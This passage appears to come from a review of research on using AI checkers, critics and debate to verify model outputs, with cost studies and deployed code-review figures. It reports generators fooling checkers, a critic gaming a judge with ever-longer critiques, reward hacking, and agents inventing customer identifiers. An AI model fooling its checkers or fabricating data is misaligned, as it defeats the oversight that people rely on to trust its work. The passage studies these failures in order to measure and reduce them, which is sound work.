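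This game also has a sneaky translator, which receives the true answer so that it can argue for a different one. The checker trains on the output of both translators.

The solver got 57.0% of 1,024 test problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were right. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. A generator trained in a version of the original game got only 22.3%, but the gap is so large that the set-up may have suited a small model badly. Kim and Lee note that this generator also had no room to reason before writing its solution, which could explain part of the gap.

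The translator's accuracy is unsurprising, since training rewarded it for copying the answer. Whether its solutions are easier to check is harder to establish, because Kim and Lee ran no tests with people. They report that the translations generally became shorter and better structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the checker in the second round than in the first. The extra steps suggest that the checker became harder to fool, but they don't show that a person would find more mistakes.

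*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes measures of legibility that don't require people, such as length, repetition, changes of direction, and whether a weaker model can finish the reasoning after seeing its start. These would be an easy first test for a translator, though a short, tidy solution can still be wrong.

In the translator design, only the translator can learn to exploit the checker's score, because the solver never receives it. However, a translation doesn't have to show how the solver reached its answer. This may not matter for a mathematical problem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on where it came from, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to know why the solver chose a particular action.

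### DeepSeekMath-V2

A proof may have no final answer to compare, so Shao and colleagues first trained a checker. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and paid experts to score a sample: 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The checker writes an analysis and a score, and its reward is 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's.

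The first checker could still invent faults under that rule, so Shao and colleagues added the second checker described earlier. They trained it on experts' grades for the first checker's analyses, and multiplied the first checker's reward by the second one's score. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But the second checker also measured this improvement, so some of it may only reflect analyses that suit that checker.

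The generator has to write a proof and then assess it. Its reward is

0.76 × (checker's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment) × (quality of the self-assessment)

The accuracy term compares the generator's score for its own proof with the checker's score, and the quality term comes from the second check. If the self-assessment gets full marks for quality, the rewards are:

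| Proof | Checker's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, but fools the checker | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The generator gets a higher reward for admitting a mistake than for hiding one that the checker finds. But as the last row shows, the self-assessment does not protect against a flawed proof that the checker accepts, because the rule compares the self-assessment with the checker's score, not with whether the proof is correct.

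The protection has to come from retraining the checker as the generator improves. The system produces many independent analyses of each new proof, and the second check tests whether the faults listed in them are real. If it confirms enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms no faults, the proof is labelled correct. The system discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with the experts' judgements.

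The procedure fails when every analysis misses a flaw in a proof. It then labels the proof as right, and the checker learns to accept others like it. Kirchner and colleagues avoided this because they had true answers. The risk may be greater here because the generator starts each round as a copy of the checker and is likely to miss the same flaws.

Even so, the competition results suggest that the generator learned to write valid proofs. Experts judged that its best proofs solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. For these contests, the system kept revising its proofs until one passed all 64 checks or it had completed 16 rounds. The problems it fully solved had proofs that passed every check, and on the others it usually identified real faults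 in its own work.

These contests contain only a few dozen problems. Shao and colleagues also report that the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 further problems, but they used their own checker to grade them. The generator was trained to score well with that checker, which gives it an advantage, so this comparison is much weaker evidence than the contest results.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) later adopted parts of the design. It too uses a second model to reward a proof checker for sound analysis, and it accepts a proof only if all eight independent checks pass.

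### Training a critic alongside the generator

The debates in the previous section's 2026 experiments relied on prompts alone. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained the debaters. The generator, a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved competition mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions and was never retrained. In the debate version, the generator's model also played a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the generator, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

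Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. Adding a critic kept the verdicts reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. A generator trained on true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

The two-point gain in peak accuracy is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters because someone without true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so can't know when to stop training. Slower training may explain part of the stability, though it wouldn't readily explain the higher peak. The debate version used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of its training went into writing solutions.

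This design needs no correct answers in training, unlike the prover-verifier game, and it doesn't require retraining the judge. But the critic can learn to exploit the judge as well. In early runs, the judge favoured longer critiques, so the critic wrote longer and longer ones until it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues stopped this with a limit of up to 150 words. They think a critic will probably exploit the judge unless something restrains it, but acknowledge that the limit can also keep the critic from explaining a real flaw clearly enough for the judge to follow.

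## Experiments that measure what checking costs

Unlike the legibility tax, the cost of running a checker recurs with every answer. A checked system should be compared with a generator given the same budget, but few of the experiments described so far made this comparison.

Experiments usually compare checking with majority voting, in which the generator answers the question several times and the system returns the most common answer. Voting only works when answers can match exactly, as numbers and multiple-choice letters can. Two proofs or business plans almost never match exactly, so these comparisons leave out much of the work people want a checker for.

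### More answers or more checks

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared voting with a checker that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. If the generator writes S solutions, the checker checks each one V times, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the cost in units of one solution is

C = S(1 + λV)

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B generated solutions to 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. A version of the same model, trained on checks written by GPT-4o, judged each solution several times, and the system returned the solution with the highest average verdict. The researchers set λ to 2 because checks tended to be longer than solutions.

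With 32 checks per solution, the checker matched voting with a quarter as many solutions, but each checked solution took as much computation as 65 unchecked ones. If a vote needs 16 solutions, the checker needs 4, and those 4 take as much computation as 260 unchecked solutions. Across all the numbers of checks that Singhi and colleagues tried, the checker needed at least 8 times as much computation to match voting. To beat the best result from voting by 3.8%, it needed 128 times as much, and on 128 problems that gain is at most about five more solved.

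With a large enough budget, checking beats voting, because voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions and any further gain had to come from checking. The checker helped most on hard problems, where its relative improvement over voting reached 30%. The most common answer to a hard problem is often wrong, and a vote can't pick out a right answer that appears only once or twice. The results were broadly the same with Qwen models, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B.

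They also worked out that, as the budget grows, the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks per solution. For example, if solutions grow with the budget to the power 0.6 and checks with the power 0.4, then a budget 100 times as large should be split so that there are about 16 times as many solutions and 6 times as many checks of each.

These results assume that the checker is as large as the generator and writes at least as much text. Both assumptions make checking expensive, and a developer can avoid them by using a smaller checker that writes less.

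### A checker that only gives a score

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a checker with 1.5 billion parameters that reads a solution once and returns a number without writing any text. They drew its training data from mathematics problems that ten models had tried, and left out any problem that all ten got right or all ten got wrong. The generator was a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

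The researchers combined the scores with voting. Suppose that the generator writes eight solutions. Four give the answer 12 and score 0.3 each, three give 15 and score 0.7 each, and one gives 40 and scores 0.9. A plain vote returns 12, and choosing the highest score returns 40. A weighted vote adds up the scores for each answer, which gives 1.2 for 12, 2.1 for 15 and 0.9 for 40, so it returns 15. Another method gives each answer the value

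average score − 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1)

where N is the number of solutions and n is how many of them give that answer. The penalty is largest for rare answers. Here the values are 0.09, 0.44 and 0.38, so 15 wins again.

The table shows accuracy with 32 solutions per problem on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, and on the GPQA science questions.

| Method | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---:|---:|
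| One solution | 51.9% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Highest score | 60.8% | 63.9% |
| Weighted vote | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| Average score with penalty | 69.1% | 65.6% |

On AIME, choosing the solution with the highest score did worse than a plain vote, so the scores were useful only when combined with the vote. Adding them to the vote gained about 2 points, and scoring 32 solutions took only 2% of the computation needed to write them.

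For comparison, Montgomery and colleagues used Heimdall, a checker with 32 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning. Checking each solution once with Heimdall took over 50% more computation than writing the solutions, and nearly 76 times as much as scoring them. Most of that 76-fold difference comes from model size, since Heimdall has about 21 times as many parameters as the scoring model. The extra text it reads and writes accounts for the remaining factor of about 3.6. Using a smaller checker might therefore reduce computation more than removing its reasoning, though a small model's reasoning may not be very useful.

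With one written check per solution, scoring combined with voting did better than written checks at every number of solutions tested, up to 128. Written checks did best with two per solution, in which case they overtook scoring at a compute budget enough to generate about 35 unchecked solutions. The paper's headline figure, an advantage of 15.3% for scoring, applies to a budget of 13.8 minutes on one graphics processor. At 15.7 minutes the advantage was 2.8%, so the larger figure depends heavily on the chosen budget.

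AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a gain of 2.5 points over voting is less than one extra problem solved. The paper's error margins are narrow because they come from drawing different solutions to the same problems. They don't measure how much the result would change with a different competition.

### Discussion against voting

Models can also check one another in a group. Each model gives an answer, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and revises its own. After a few rounds, the group votes. Researchers call this multi-agent debate, but "discussion" describes it better because there is usually no judge and no model has to take an opposing side. The experiments below provide little evidence about debates decided by a weaker judge.

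A discussion among three models over three rounds produces nine answers, so to be worthwhile it should beat a vote among nine independent answers. *Debate or Vote* (2025) separated the effect of voting from that of discussion and concluded that voting accounts for most of the gains that others had credited to discussion. For Qwen2.5-7B, voting alone raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 72.1% to 76.9%.

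*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) repeated the comparison with 23 models. Discussion beat a single answer but lost its advantage against a vote over nine answers from the same model, so spending the same budget on independent answers worked at least as well. Nearly all the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. Pooled accuracy rose from 84.6% after one round to 87.2% after two, then stayed flat up to five. More answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Teams of different models overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of identical models, which fits the evidence for cross-family checking.

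Counting answers also makes discussion look more efficient than it is, because the models have to read a longer transcript in each round, while independent answers can all be generated at once. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, counted tokens instead. They compared discussion among identical models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with self-correction, in which each model revises its answer without seeing the others. Discussion used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens and was never more accurate.

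The groups went wrong in three ways. Models uncritically adopted the majority's answer in up to 85.5% of cases. Reading other models' reasoning also led them to abandon right answers, at a rate of up to 70% in the worst configuration. The final vote sometimes discarded a right answer that one of the models had found, which lowered accuracy by up to 32 percentage points.

At least one paper is an exception. *MADIAVE* (2025) tested models on inferring product attributes that a shop listing doesn't state outright. Two copies of GPT-4o that discussed each product for five rounds were right 87.9% of the time, against 86.7% for a vote over ten separate answers. The gap was larger for household goods (85.8% against 83.2%), which *MADIAVE* treats as a harder category. Both methods called the model ten times, but the discussion calls were probably longer, so the budgets weren't quite equal.

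### Checking every action of an agent

An agent that cancels flights or issues refunds can't use majority voting, because it can't carry out nine versions of the job and keep the most common result. For such an agent, the baseline is the same agent without a checker.

*The Verifier Tax* ran this comparison on customer service tasks for an airline and an online shop. A language model played the customer, and the agent had to follow written rules, such as verifying the customer's identity before changing a booking. An episode counted as a success if the database ended up in the right state, and as a safe success if the agent also broke no rules. The study ran each of 165 tasks three times with every combination of two open models and three designs, for 2,970 episodes.

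In the plain design, the agent's actions took effect immediately. The other two designs added a planner and a checker that could reject an action before it took effect. In one of these, the checker's prompt also contained the company's rules. The table compares that design with the plain one.

| Model and setting | Tokens, plain | Tokens, checked | Success, plain | Success, checked | Safe success, plain | Safe success, checked |
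|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 32,500 | 90,100 | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 32,100 | 83,300 | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 58,300 | 128,700 | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 52,900 | 107,700 | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The checked designs made 1.6 to 2.2 times as many calls to the model. Token use rose more, by the factor of 2.0 to 2.8 given earlier, because the model rereads the accumulated plans and objections at every call. In the worst 5% of GLM-4-9B's airline episodes, the design in the table used at least 335,000 tokens. The planner accounts for part of this overhead, so the figures overstate how much the checker alone adds.

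For that money, the agents gained almost no safe successes. Yet the paper reports that checkers intercepted up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, with the 94% coming from GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. Nearly all of the successes in that setting still involved a violation (20.9 of the 21.5 percentage points). These results are hard to reconcile unless the checker could not detect the most common violation.

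That violation was making up identifiers. In one episode without a checker, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share personal details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the zip code 12345, the software accepted the search, and the episode counted as a success. Such a request has a name and a zip code in the right places, so a checker would have to trace where they came from to detect the violation. The paper reports that checkers working from text alone struggle to do this.

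The paper also emphasises how rarely agents recovered after the checker rejected an action, with rates from 21% down to nearly zero. It counts an episode as a recovery if it included a rejection and still ended in success, but these agents seldom succeeded even without a rejection. Episodes without rejections or software errors succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for those with only a rejection and 7.7% for those with both. A rejection alone therefore seems to have done little harm to the agent's chances. One of the lowest recovery figures, zero for safety rejections of GPT-OSS-20B in the shop, is based on three cases.

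In each run, one small model served as the planner, the agent and the checker, so this was self-checking by models that were bad at the job. The design also let an action through after a third rejection in a row, but this happened in only 28 episodes, and only one of those succeeded. In those episodes, the checker gave the same reason all three times, and the agent repeated its mistake. A larger model might use the objection to correct its action, which would make the same overhead far more worthwhile.

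### One check at the end

Checking only the finished job is much cheaper. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) tested this on a newer version of the same shop, with six models and sixteen tasks. A harness is the software around a model that supplies plans, runs tools and determines when a job is done. The checker was the same model as the agent. It received at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and had no access to the database.

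Despite seeing so little, the checker rejected 83 of 137 wrong outcomes (61%) and 16 of 92 right ones (17%). Before the check, the system would have treated a wrong outcome as complete in 57% of episodes, compared with 21% after it and 58% for agents without a checker.

Zhang and colleagues also tested other additions to the harness:

| Set-up | Right outcomes | Wrong outcomes treated as complete | Cost per episode |
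|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent alone | 37.9% | 58.3% | 1.4 cents |
| With a prewritten plan | 48.1% | 50.2% | 1.4 cents |
| With review and repair | 36.2% | 57.0% | 2.7 cents |
| With a final check | 40.2% | 21.0% | 1.6 cents |
| With all components | 35.9% | 18.3% | 7.4 cents |

The final check ran after the job was over, so it can't have caused the small rise in correct outcomes. It only affects which outcomes the system accepts. It also costs far less than checking every action. With one of the models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, episodes with a final check used about 2% more tokens than those without. Review and repair doubled the cost and had no measurable benefit.

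About 39% of the outcomes that passed the check were still wrong (48 wrong, at most 76 right). The checker more than doubled the odds that an accepted outcome was right, but the agents' initial success rate was so low that accepted outcomes were still too unreliable to depend on. A rejection also comes too late to undo what the agent has done. If the agent has already refunded the wrong order, someone still has to find the refund and reverse it.

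The paper estimates what each addition is worth in money. If accepting a wrong outcome costs $2, the prewritten plan is the most valuable addition, but if it costs $200, the final check is worth nearly three times as much as the plan. These estimates leave out the cost of right outcomes that the checker withholds. Over all 229 episodes, the check cost less than $2 in total, stopped 83 wrong outcomes and withheld 16 right ones. It therefore saves money if accepting a wrong outcome costs more than about a fifth of what withholding a right one does, plus a couple of cents. Most businesses would easily meet that condition.

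The checker did worse in a small trial with airline tasks. It again rejected 61% of wrong outcomes (25 of 41), but it also rejected 41% of right ones (7 of 17). With so few cases, the true rate of false rejections could be much lower or higher, but the result is a reason not to assume that error rates measured on one kind of task apply to another.

### False alarms when errors are rare

More than half of the agents' outcomes in the shop were wrong. In many real uses errors are rare, and most of the effort of checking then comes from people following up false alarms. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows this with a test of tools that look for fabricated or garbled references in scientific papers. Conferences have started to use such tools because language models invent plausible references.

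The test set contains 2,526 references, some real and some with one of 14 kinds of error, such as an invented paper, swapped authors or a changed word in the title. The main results come from 1,119 of these references, 54% of which are wrong. The researchers tested language models working from memory, language models that could search databases, and their own program, bibtex-updater, which uses fixed rules to compare each reference with database records. They developed the program alongside the test, so its results are an upper limit on what to expect elsewhere.

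Error rates measured on a test set in which half the references are wrong can mislead people who handle the flags. Kim and colleagues give a rough estimate that only about 2% of references in submitted papers are wrong, so the table applies the measured rates to 1,000 references, 20 of them wrong.

| Checker | Wrong references flagged (of 20) | Real references flagged (of 980) | Share of flags that are errors | Model cost | Typical delay per reference |
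|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 | 49 | 16% | $3.30 | 11 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 158 | 10% | $3.00 | 7 s |
| GPT-5.1 | 17 | 403 | 4% | $1.55 | 2 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18 | 688 | 3% | $0.25 | 7 s |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 19 | 468 | 4% | $5.61 | 9 s |
| bibtex-updater | 16 | 50 | 25% | about $0 | – |

On the test set, 87% of the items Sonnet flagged were real errors. At a realistic error rate, only 10% would be. Similarly, when a generator is very accurate, most of the answers that a checker rejects are right.

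The model costs, which are estimated from list prices, hardly matter compared with the time a person spends checking flags. If each flag takes two minutes to check, Sonnet's 176 flags take about six hours and GPT-5.1's 420 take about fourteen, so using GPT-5.1 saves $1.45 but adds about eight hours of work. Small models do even worse. Four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters each flagged at least 94% of the real references, so a person would have to check nearly everything.

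Paying for database searches helped GPT-5.1 catch more errors, but it also flagged even more real references. It tended to treat one missing record as proof that a reference was invented, although no database covers every paper. Applying different rules to the same three databases isolated this effect. Flagging a reference if any database lacked it caught 84% of the errors but also flagged 73% of the real references. Flagging only references missing from all three cut false alarms to 5% but caught just 25% of the errors, because a reference that gives a real paper the wrong authors still has a matching title. The bibtex-updater program also looks for contradictions between the reference and the record it finds, so it catches 82% of the errors with about the same number of false alarms.

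A false alarm rate can also change even if nobody changes the system. Between May and September 2026, the share of real references that Claude Opus 4.7 flagged rose from 7% to 15% in the same test. GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of real papers from 2021 to 2023, but 76% of those from 2024 and 2025, many of them too new to be in its training data. A team that measured the rate only once and planned reviewers' time around it would soon have too few reviewers.

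### Quick checks first

One way to cut these costs is to use a cheap checker for the easy cases and an expensive one for the rest. Kim and colleagues ran bibtex-updater first and allowed it to mark references as uncertain. It settled 882 of the 1,119 references. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model that was given database access, checked the other 237 (21%).

If references that neither stage could settle count as flagged, this arrangement caught 99% of the errors and flagged 3.7% of the real references. When Sonnet checked every reference itself, with the program available as a tool, it also caught 99% of the errors but flagged 43% of the real references. The staged version used the expensive checker about a fifth as often and raised less than a tenth as many false alarms. False alarms fell because Sonnet never saw the real references that the program had already cleared, so it couldn't flag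 them.

The saving should be larger in practice. By the published counts, at most 21 of the 513 real references went on to the second stage. If only 2% of references were wrong, at most about 5% of the list would reach the language model. This assumes that the program finds papers in the field as reliably as it found the machine-learning papers it was tested on, which is doubtful for subjects that the databases cover badly.

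*Solve-Detect-Verify* (2025) applies the same idea to mathematical reasoning. Reasoning models often keep generating text long after reaching an answer, so the system detects when a solution is complete and stops the generator there. It then runs several short checks, and runs a slow, detailed one only if their results disagree.

Stopping early cut token use to 67% of the normal amount on AIME 2024 and 43% on problems from a Chinese olympiad. On its own, it lowered accuracy on the olympiad problems from 55.5% to 44.4%. Adding eight short checks brought that accuracy back to 55.5%, and raised accuracy above the generator's normal level on AIME 2024 (from 56.6% to 73.3%) and AIME 2025 (from 43.3% to 50.0%). The AIME gains are five problems out of 30 in 2024 and two out of 30 in 2025, so only the 2024 gain is large enough to take seriously, and even that could be partly luck.

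### Checking only risky outputs

A system can also skip the check when an output is probably right or a mistake would do little harm. The earlier condition for when a single check is worth its cost shows how much difference this can make. Suppose 5 of 100 answers are wrong, and some sign of doubt flags 20 answers, including 3 of the 5 wrong ones. The checker and the costs are the same as in the earlier example.

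| Which answers the system checks | Share wrong | A check pays if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 100 | 5% | 14 |
| The 20 doubtful ones | 15% | 4.6 |
| The other 80 | 2.5% | 28 |

If a mistake costs 10, checking every answer loses money, but checking only the doubtful fifth makes money. If a mistake costs 50, it is worth checking every answer, including those that look safe.

A good sign of doubt is hard to find. Disagreement between a few sampled answers is a common choice, since it takes little computation beyond the samples themselves. But it misses errors that a model repeats every time, and it may not show where a check would help. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) used three sampled answers to decide which problems to send to a group discussion. The signal identified problems where discussion did no harm, but not those where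 it helped. On average, discussion was only slightly better than voting there too, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

For agents, the type of action is a more dependable guide to what needs checking than the model's confidence. Looking up an order, unlike cancelling it, changes nothing. In *The Verifier Tax*, checkers sometimes missed this distinction and rejected harmless lookups that an agent needs to identify a customer. Checking only actions that change something would avoid those rejections and the tokens spent on them, although the study didn't measure how much this would save.

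### Ordinary programs

A program can replace the checking model when a rule is exact. *The Verifier Tax* proposes such a program to catch the made-up identifiers. Before each action, it would confirm that every customer or order number in the action had appeared in an earlier database result. This would take almost no computation. The program is still only a proposal, and it would also block a correct number that the customer had typed in, unless the programmer allowed for that.

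The reference checkers show what such a program can and can't catch. The simplest one only tests whether a reference's DOI, the permanent identifier that many papers have, leads anywhere. It costs nothing and wrongly flags 4% of real references, but it catches only 22% of errors. The more elaborate bibtex-updater was also tested on references that ChatGPT had produced for essays in 42 subjects, which are a fairer test than references the researchers constructed themselves. It caught all 139 invented works but only 3 of 12 real works listed with the wrong authors.

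GPT-5.1 working from memory also caught 3 of those 12. With the program as a tool, it gave a verdict on 7 of them and caught 4. Across the whole set, the combination flagged 4.5% of real references, compared with 7.6% for the program alone and 28.5% for the model alone. The same combination had flagged 47% of real references in the main test. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the journal articles in the ChatGPT set, which the databases cover well, so the program rarely returned an ambiguous result that the model could misread.

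## Evidence from deployed systems and surveys

Unlike the researchers in the experiments, a company that uses a checker in its daily work usually doesn't know which answers are right, so it counts things that are easier to see, such as how often programmers act on the checker's comments or later undo a change. Most of the published figures come from code review, in which others examine a programmer's proposed change, called a pull request, before anyone merges it into the main version of the code. Agents now write many of these changes. The companies that publish the most detailed figures also sell the checkers, which is a reason to look closely at what each figure measures.

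### How the Claude Code team reviews changes

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Claude writes about 90% of its code. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describe what happens to a typical change:

1. Before submission, Claude runs the tests and shows the output. A second agent then reads the change in a fresh context, without the conversation in which the first agent wrote it.
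2. After submission, ordinary programs build the product and run tests on each platform. Any failure blocks the change.
3. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each bug they report. A security review runs separately.
4. A classifier rates the risk of the change, which determines whether no one, one person or two people must approve it.
5. The system repeats the tests with the latest version of the code. New features usually reach Anthropic's employees first and the public gradually, so that engineers can switch off a feature that causes trouble.

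A Japanese summary of the post, @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」* (2026), gives more detail on the votes and the risk ratings. The system posts a bug only if enough agents agree that it is real, and it drops remarks about style alone. Every posted comment blocks the change until someone fixes the problem or gives a reason for leaving it. Edits to documentation and to features that only employees can use need no human approval if the automated reviews find nothing. Ordinary product changes need approval from one person, and the riskiest code needs it from two. A second classifier can require human approval even when the first one doesn't.

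The votes can only remove bug reports, so they reduce false alarms but can't catch a bug that all of the first agents missed. Adding voters therefore can't help the system catch more bugs, and if the voters are too strict, it will catch fewer.

The team wants most changes to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, without increasing reverts (merged changes that engineers have to undo) or incidents. It tracks how many people approve each change and how long a change waits for a person. It is therefore trying to reduce human time and delay, which the experiments also showed can matter far more than the price of the model.

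### Fewer reverts

From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that engineers reverted fell by more than 40%. @IT's headline pairs the fall in reverts with a figure of 30,000 changes a day, but that figure is for a separate repository that Anthropic uses for other code. The increase in merged changes and the fall in reverts are good evidence that the whole process coped with the extra volume, but they don't show how much the AI reviewer contributed.

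The mix of changes may have shifted. Suppose the team merged 1,000 ordinary changes in June and reverted 4% of them. In September it merges 1,000 similar changes plus 1,000 low-risk ones, and it reverts only 0.5% of the low-risk ones. The overall revert rate falls from 4% to 2.25%, a drop of 44%, even though no check has improved. Such a shift is plausible because agents make small changes easy to write.

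The team also invested heavily in ways to undo mistakes quickly. If engineers can switch off a faulty feature and repair it later, they may never have to revert the change that introduced it. The model that writes the code may also have improved over the summer. When the post appeared on 15 October, the September changes had been in the code for only two to six weeks, so some of their bugs may not have been found yet.

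The number of failures can rise even when the share of reverts falls. If merges doubled and the share of them that were reverted fell by 40%, the number of reverts would rise by 20%.

The team could isolate the reviewer's effect by hiding its comments on a random sample of low-risk changes and comparing how often these and other low-risk changes later caused trouble. @IT describes a different test. Engineers collected past changes that had led to incidents or reverts and confirmed where each bug was. They now run the AI reviewer on the collection every day. This shows whether a new prompt or model catches more of the known bugs, but it can't cover bugs that nobody has noticed.

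The team has no automatic control that would require more human approvals when reverts or incidents rise. Its engineers want one before they let more changes merge without human approval.

### Fifty rounds in one night

An agent can also respond to the reviewer's comments. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, explains that an agent on the team commonly works on the problems a reviewer has found, so the author returns to a change that already has a first round of fixes. This avoids interrupting the author, but it also removes the person who would have ignored a trivial comment. According to @IT, agents act on every minor remark, and each response triggers another review.

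One internal change went through more than fifty rounds of review and repair in a single night, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) also reports. When the team checked the history of the code that the reviewer kept criticising, they found that about 59% of it had been there since the first review. The reviewer had been finding a few more of the old bugs in each round.

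The team then changed its rules for repeat reviews. A developer who writes under the name paddo describes one of them: after three rounds, the reviewer stops and asks the author to rethink the change (paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*). The figures for internal changes improved:

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Changes that passed after one round | 65% | 78% |
| Changes that needed five or more rounds | 8.9% | 1.5% |
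| Average number of reviews before passing | 2.08 | 1.32 |

Some of this improvement follows from the new rules, since a reviewer told to stop after three rounds will rarely reach five. A reviewer could also lower the average to one round by approving everything. The team therefore tracks the share of bugs caught as well as the number of rounds, because the number of rounds alone is a poor measure of quality.

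### What a commercial review costs

Anthropic sells a version of this reviewer. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026), a review costs $15 to $25 and takes about 20 minutes on average. Larger and more complex changes cost more. According to the product's documentation, *Code Review*, each agent looks for a different class of problem, and a further step checks the suspected bugs against what the code does.

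If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, a $20 review costs as much as 12 minutes of work. The contractors in the CriticGPT experiment typically spent about 50 minutes on a review, so $20 is a low price for a careful one. But the product only posts comments and leaves the approval to a person. The $20 is therefore an additional expense unless the comments shorten that person's work or prevent later repairs.

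At $20 per review, the team's earlier average of 2.08 reviews per change would cost about $42, and the later average of 1.32 would cost about $26. These estimates apply the commercial price to Anthropic's internal figures, so they are only a rough guide to what a customer would pay.

The announcement also reports how often the reviewer finds something:

| Size of the change | Changes with at least one finding | Average number of findings |
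|---|---:|---:|
| Over 1,000 lines | 84% | 7.5 |
| Under 50 lines | 31% | 0.5 |

The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% before it used the system to 54% afterwards. This share would rise even if many of the comments were wrong.

Anthropic reports that engineers mark fewer than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. The share that are actually wrong could be much higher, because engineers may ignore a wrong comment without marking it, or make a harmless edit to get rid of it. If they mark only one wrong finding in 20, a figure of 1% would mean that 20% of findings are wrong. The figure therefore doesn't establish that more than 99% of findings are real problems, which would be far better than any critic achieved in the experiments. The announcement also gives no estimate of how many bugs the reviewer misses.

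In one reported case, the reviewing model caught a one-line change that would have broken the login system of a live service. The engineer said afterwards that they wouldn't have noticed the problem. If preventing such a failure saves $10,000, one catch like this in every 500 reviews is enough to cover the cost of the reviews.

### Fewer comments at OpenAI

OpenAI automatically reviews all of its own pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues write that the company chose to have its reviewer catch fewer bugs than it could so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because programmers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. Developers can adjust this balance with written instructions, from reporting only faults that are both certain and serious to reporting as much as possible.

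OpenAI prefers the opposite balance for the checks it uses while training models to write code, accepting oversensitive checks in order to catch as many possible mistakes as it can. These checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a deployed reviewer often has to infer what the programmer intended. False alarms during training don't take up programmers' time, but a generator trained to pass oversensitive checks may become overly cautious.

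By October 2025, the deployed reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. It commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's agent Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people.

These percentages measure how often people acted on comments, not how often the comments were correct. An author may skip a correct comment because the problem is minor, or follow a wrong one because Codex can make the edit in seconds. The lower figure for Codex's own code could mean that more of the comments on it were wrong, or that people care less about code they didn't write. Comparing OpenAI's 52.7% with Anthropic's figure of under 1% doesn't show which company's product is better, because the first is the share of comments that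 people acted on and the second is the share that people took the trouble to call wrong.

Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes, but they give no number. They warn that teams could begin to treat a review without comments as a guarantee.

### One model family throughout

The bug hunters, the voters and the security reviewer in Anthropic's process are all Claude, and Claude also writes most of the code. paddo objects that five copies of Claude will share any blind spot one of them has. The same objection applies to OpenAI's arrangement, because its reviewer and code generator are the same underlying model. In controlled experiments, checkers from a different model family raised accuracy more than checkers from the generator's own family did, which supports the general point.

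The objection weakens the AI review more than it weakens the whole process, because the tests, the trial period among employees and the human approvals can all catch a bug that every copy of Claude has overlooked. But if Claude also wrote the tests, they are less independent than they look, because the same misunderstanding can appear in both the code and the tests.

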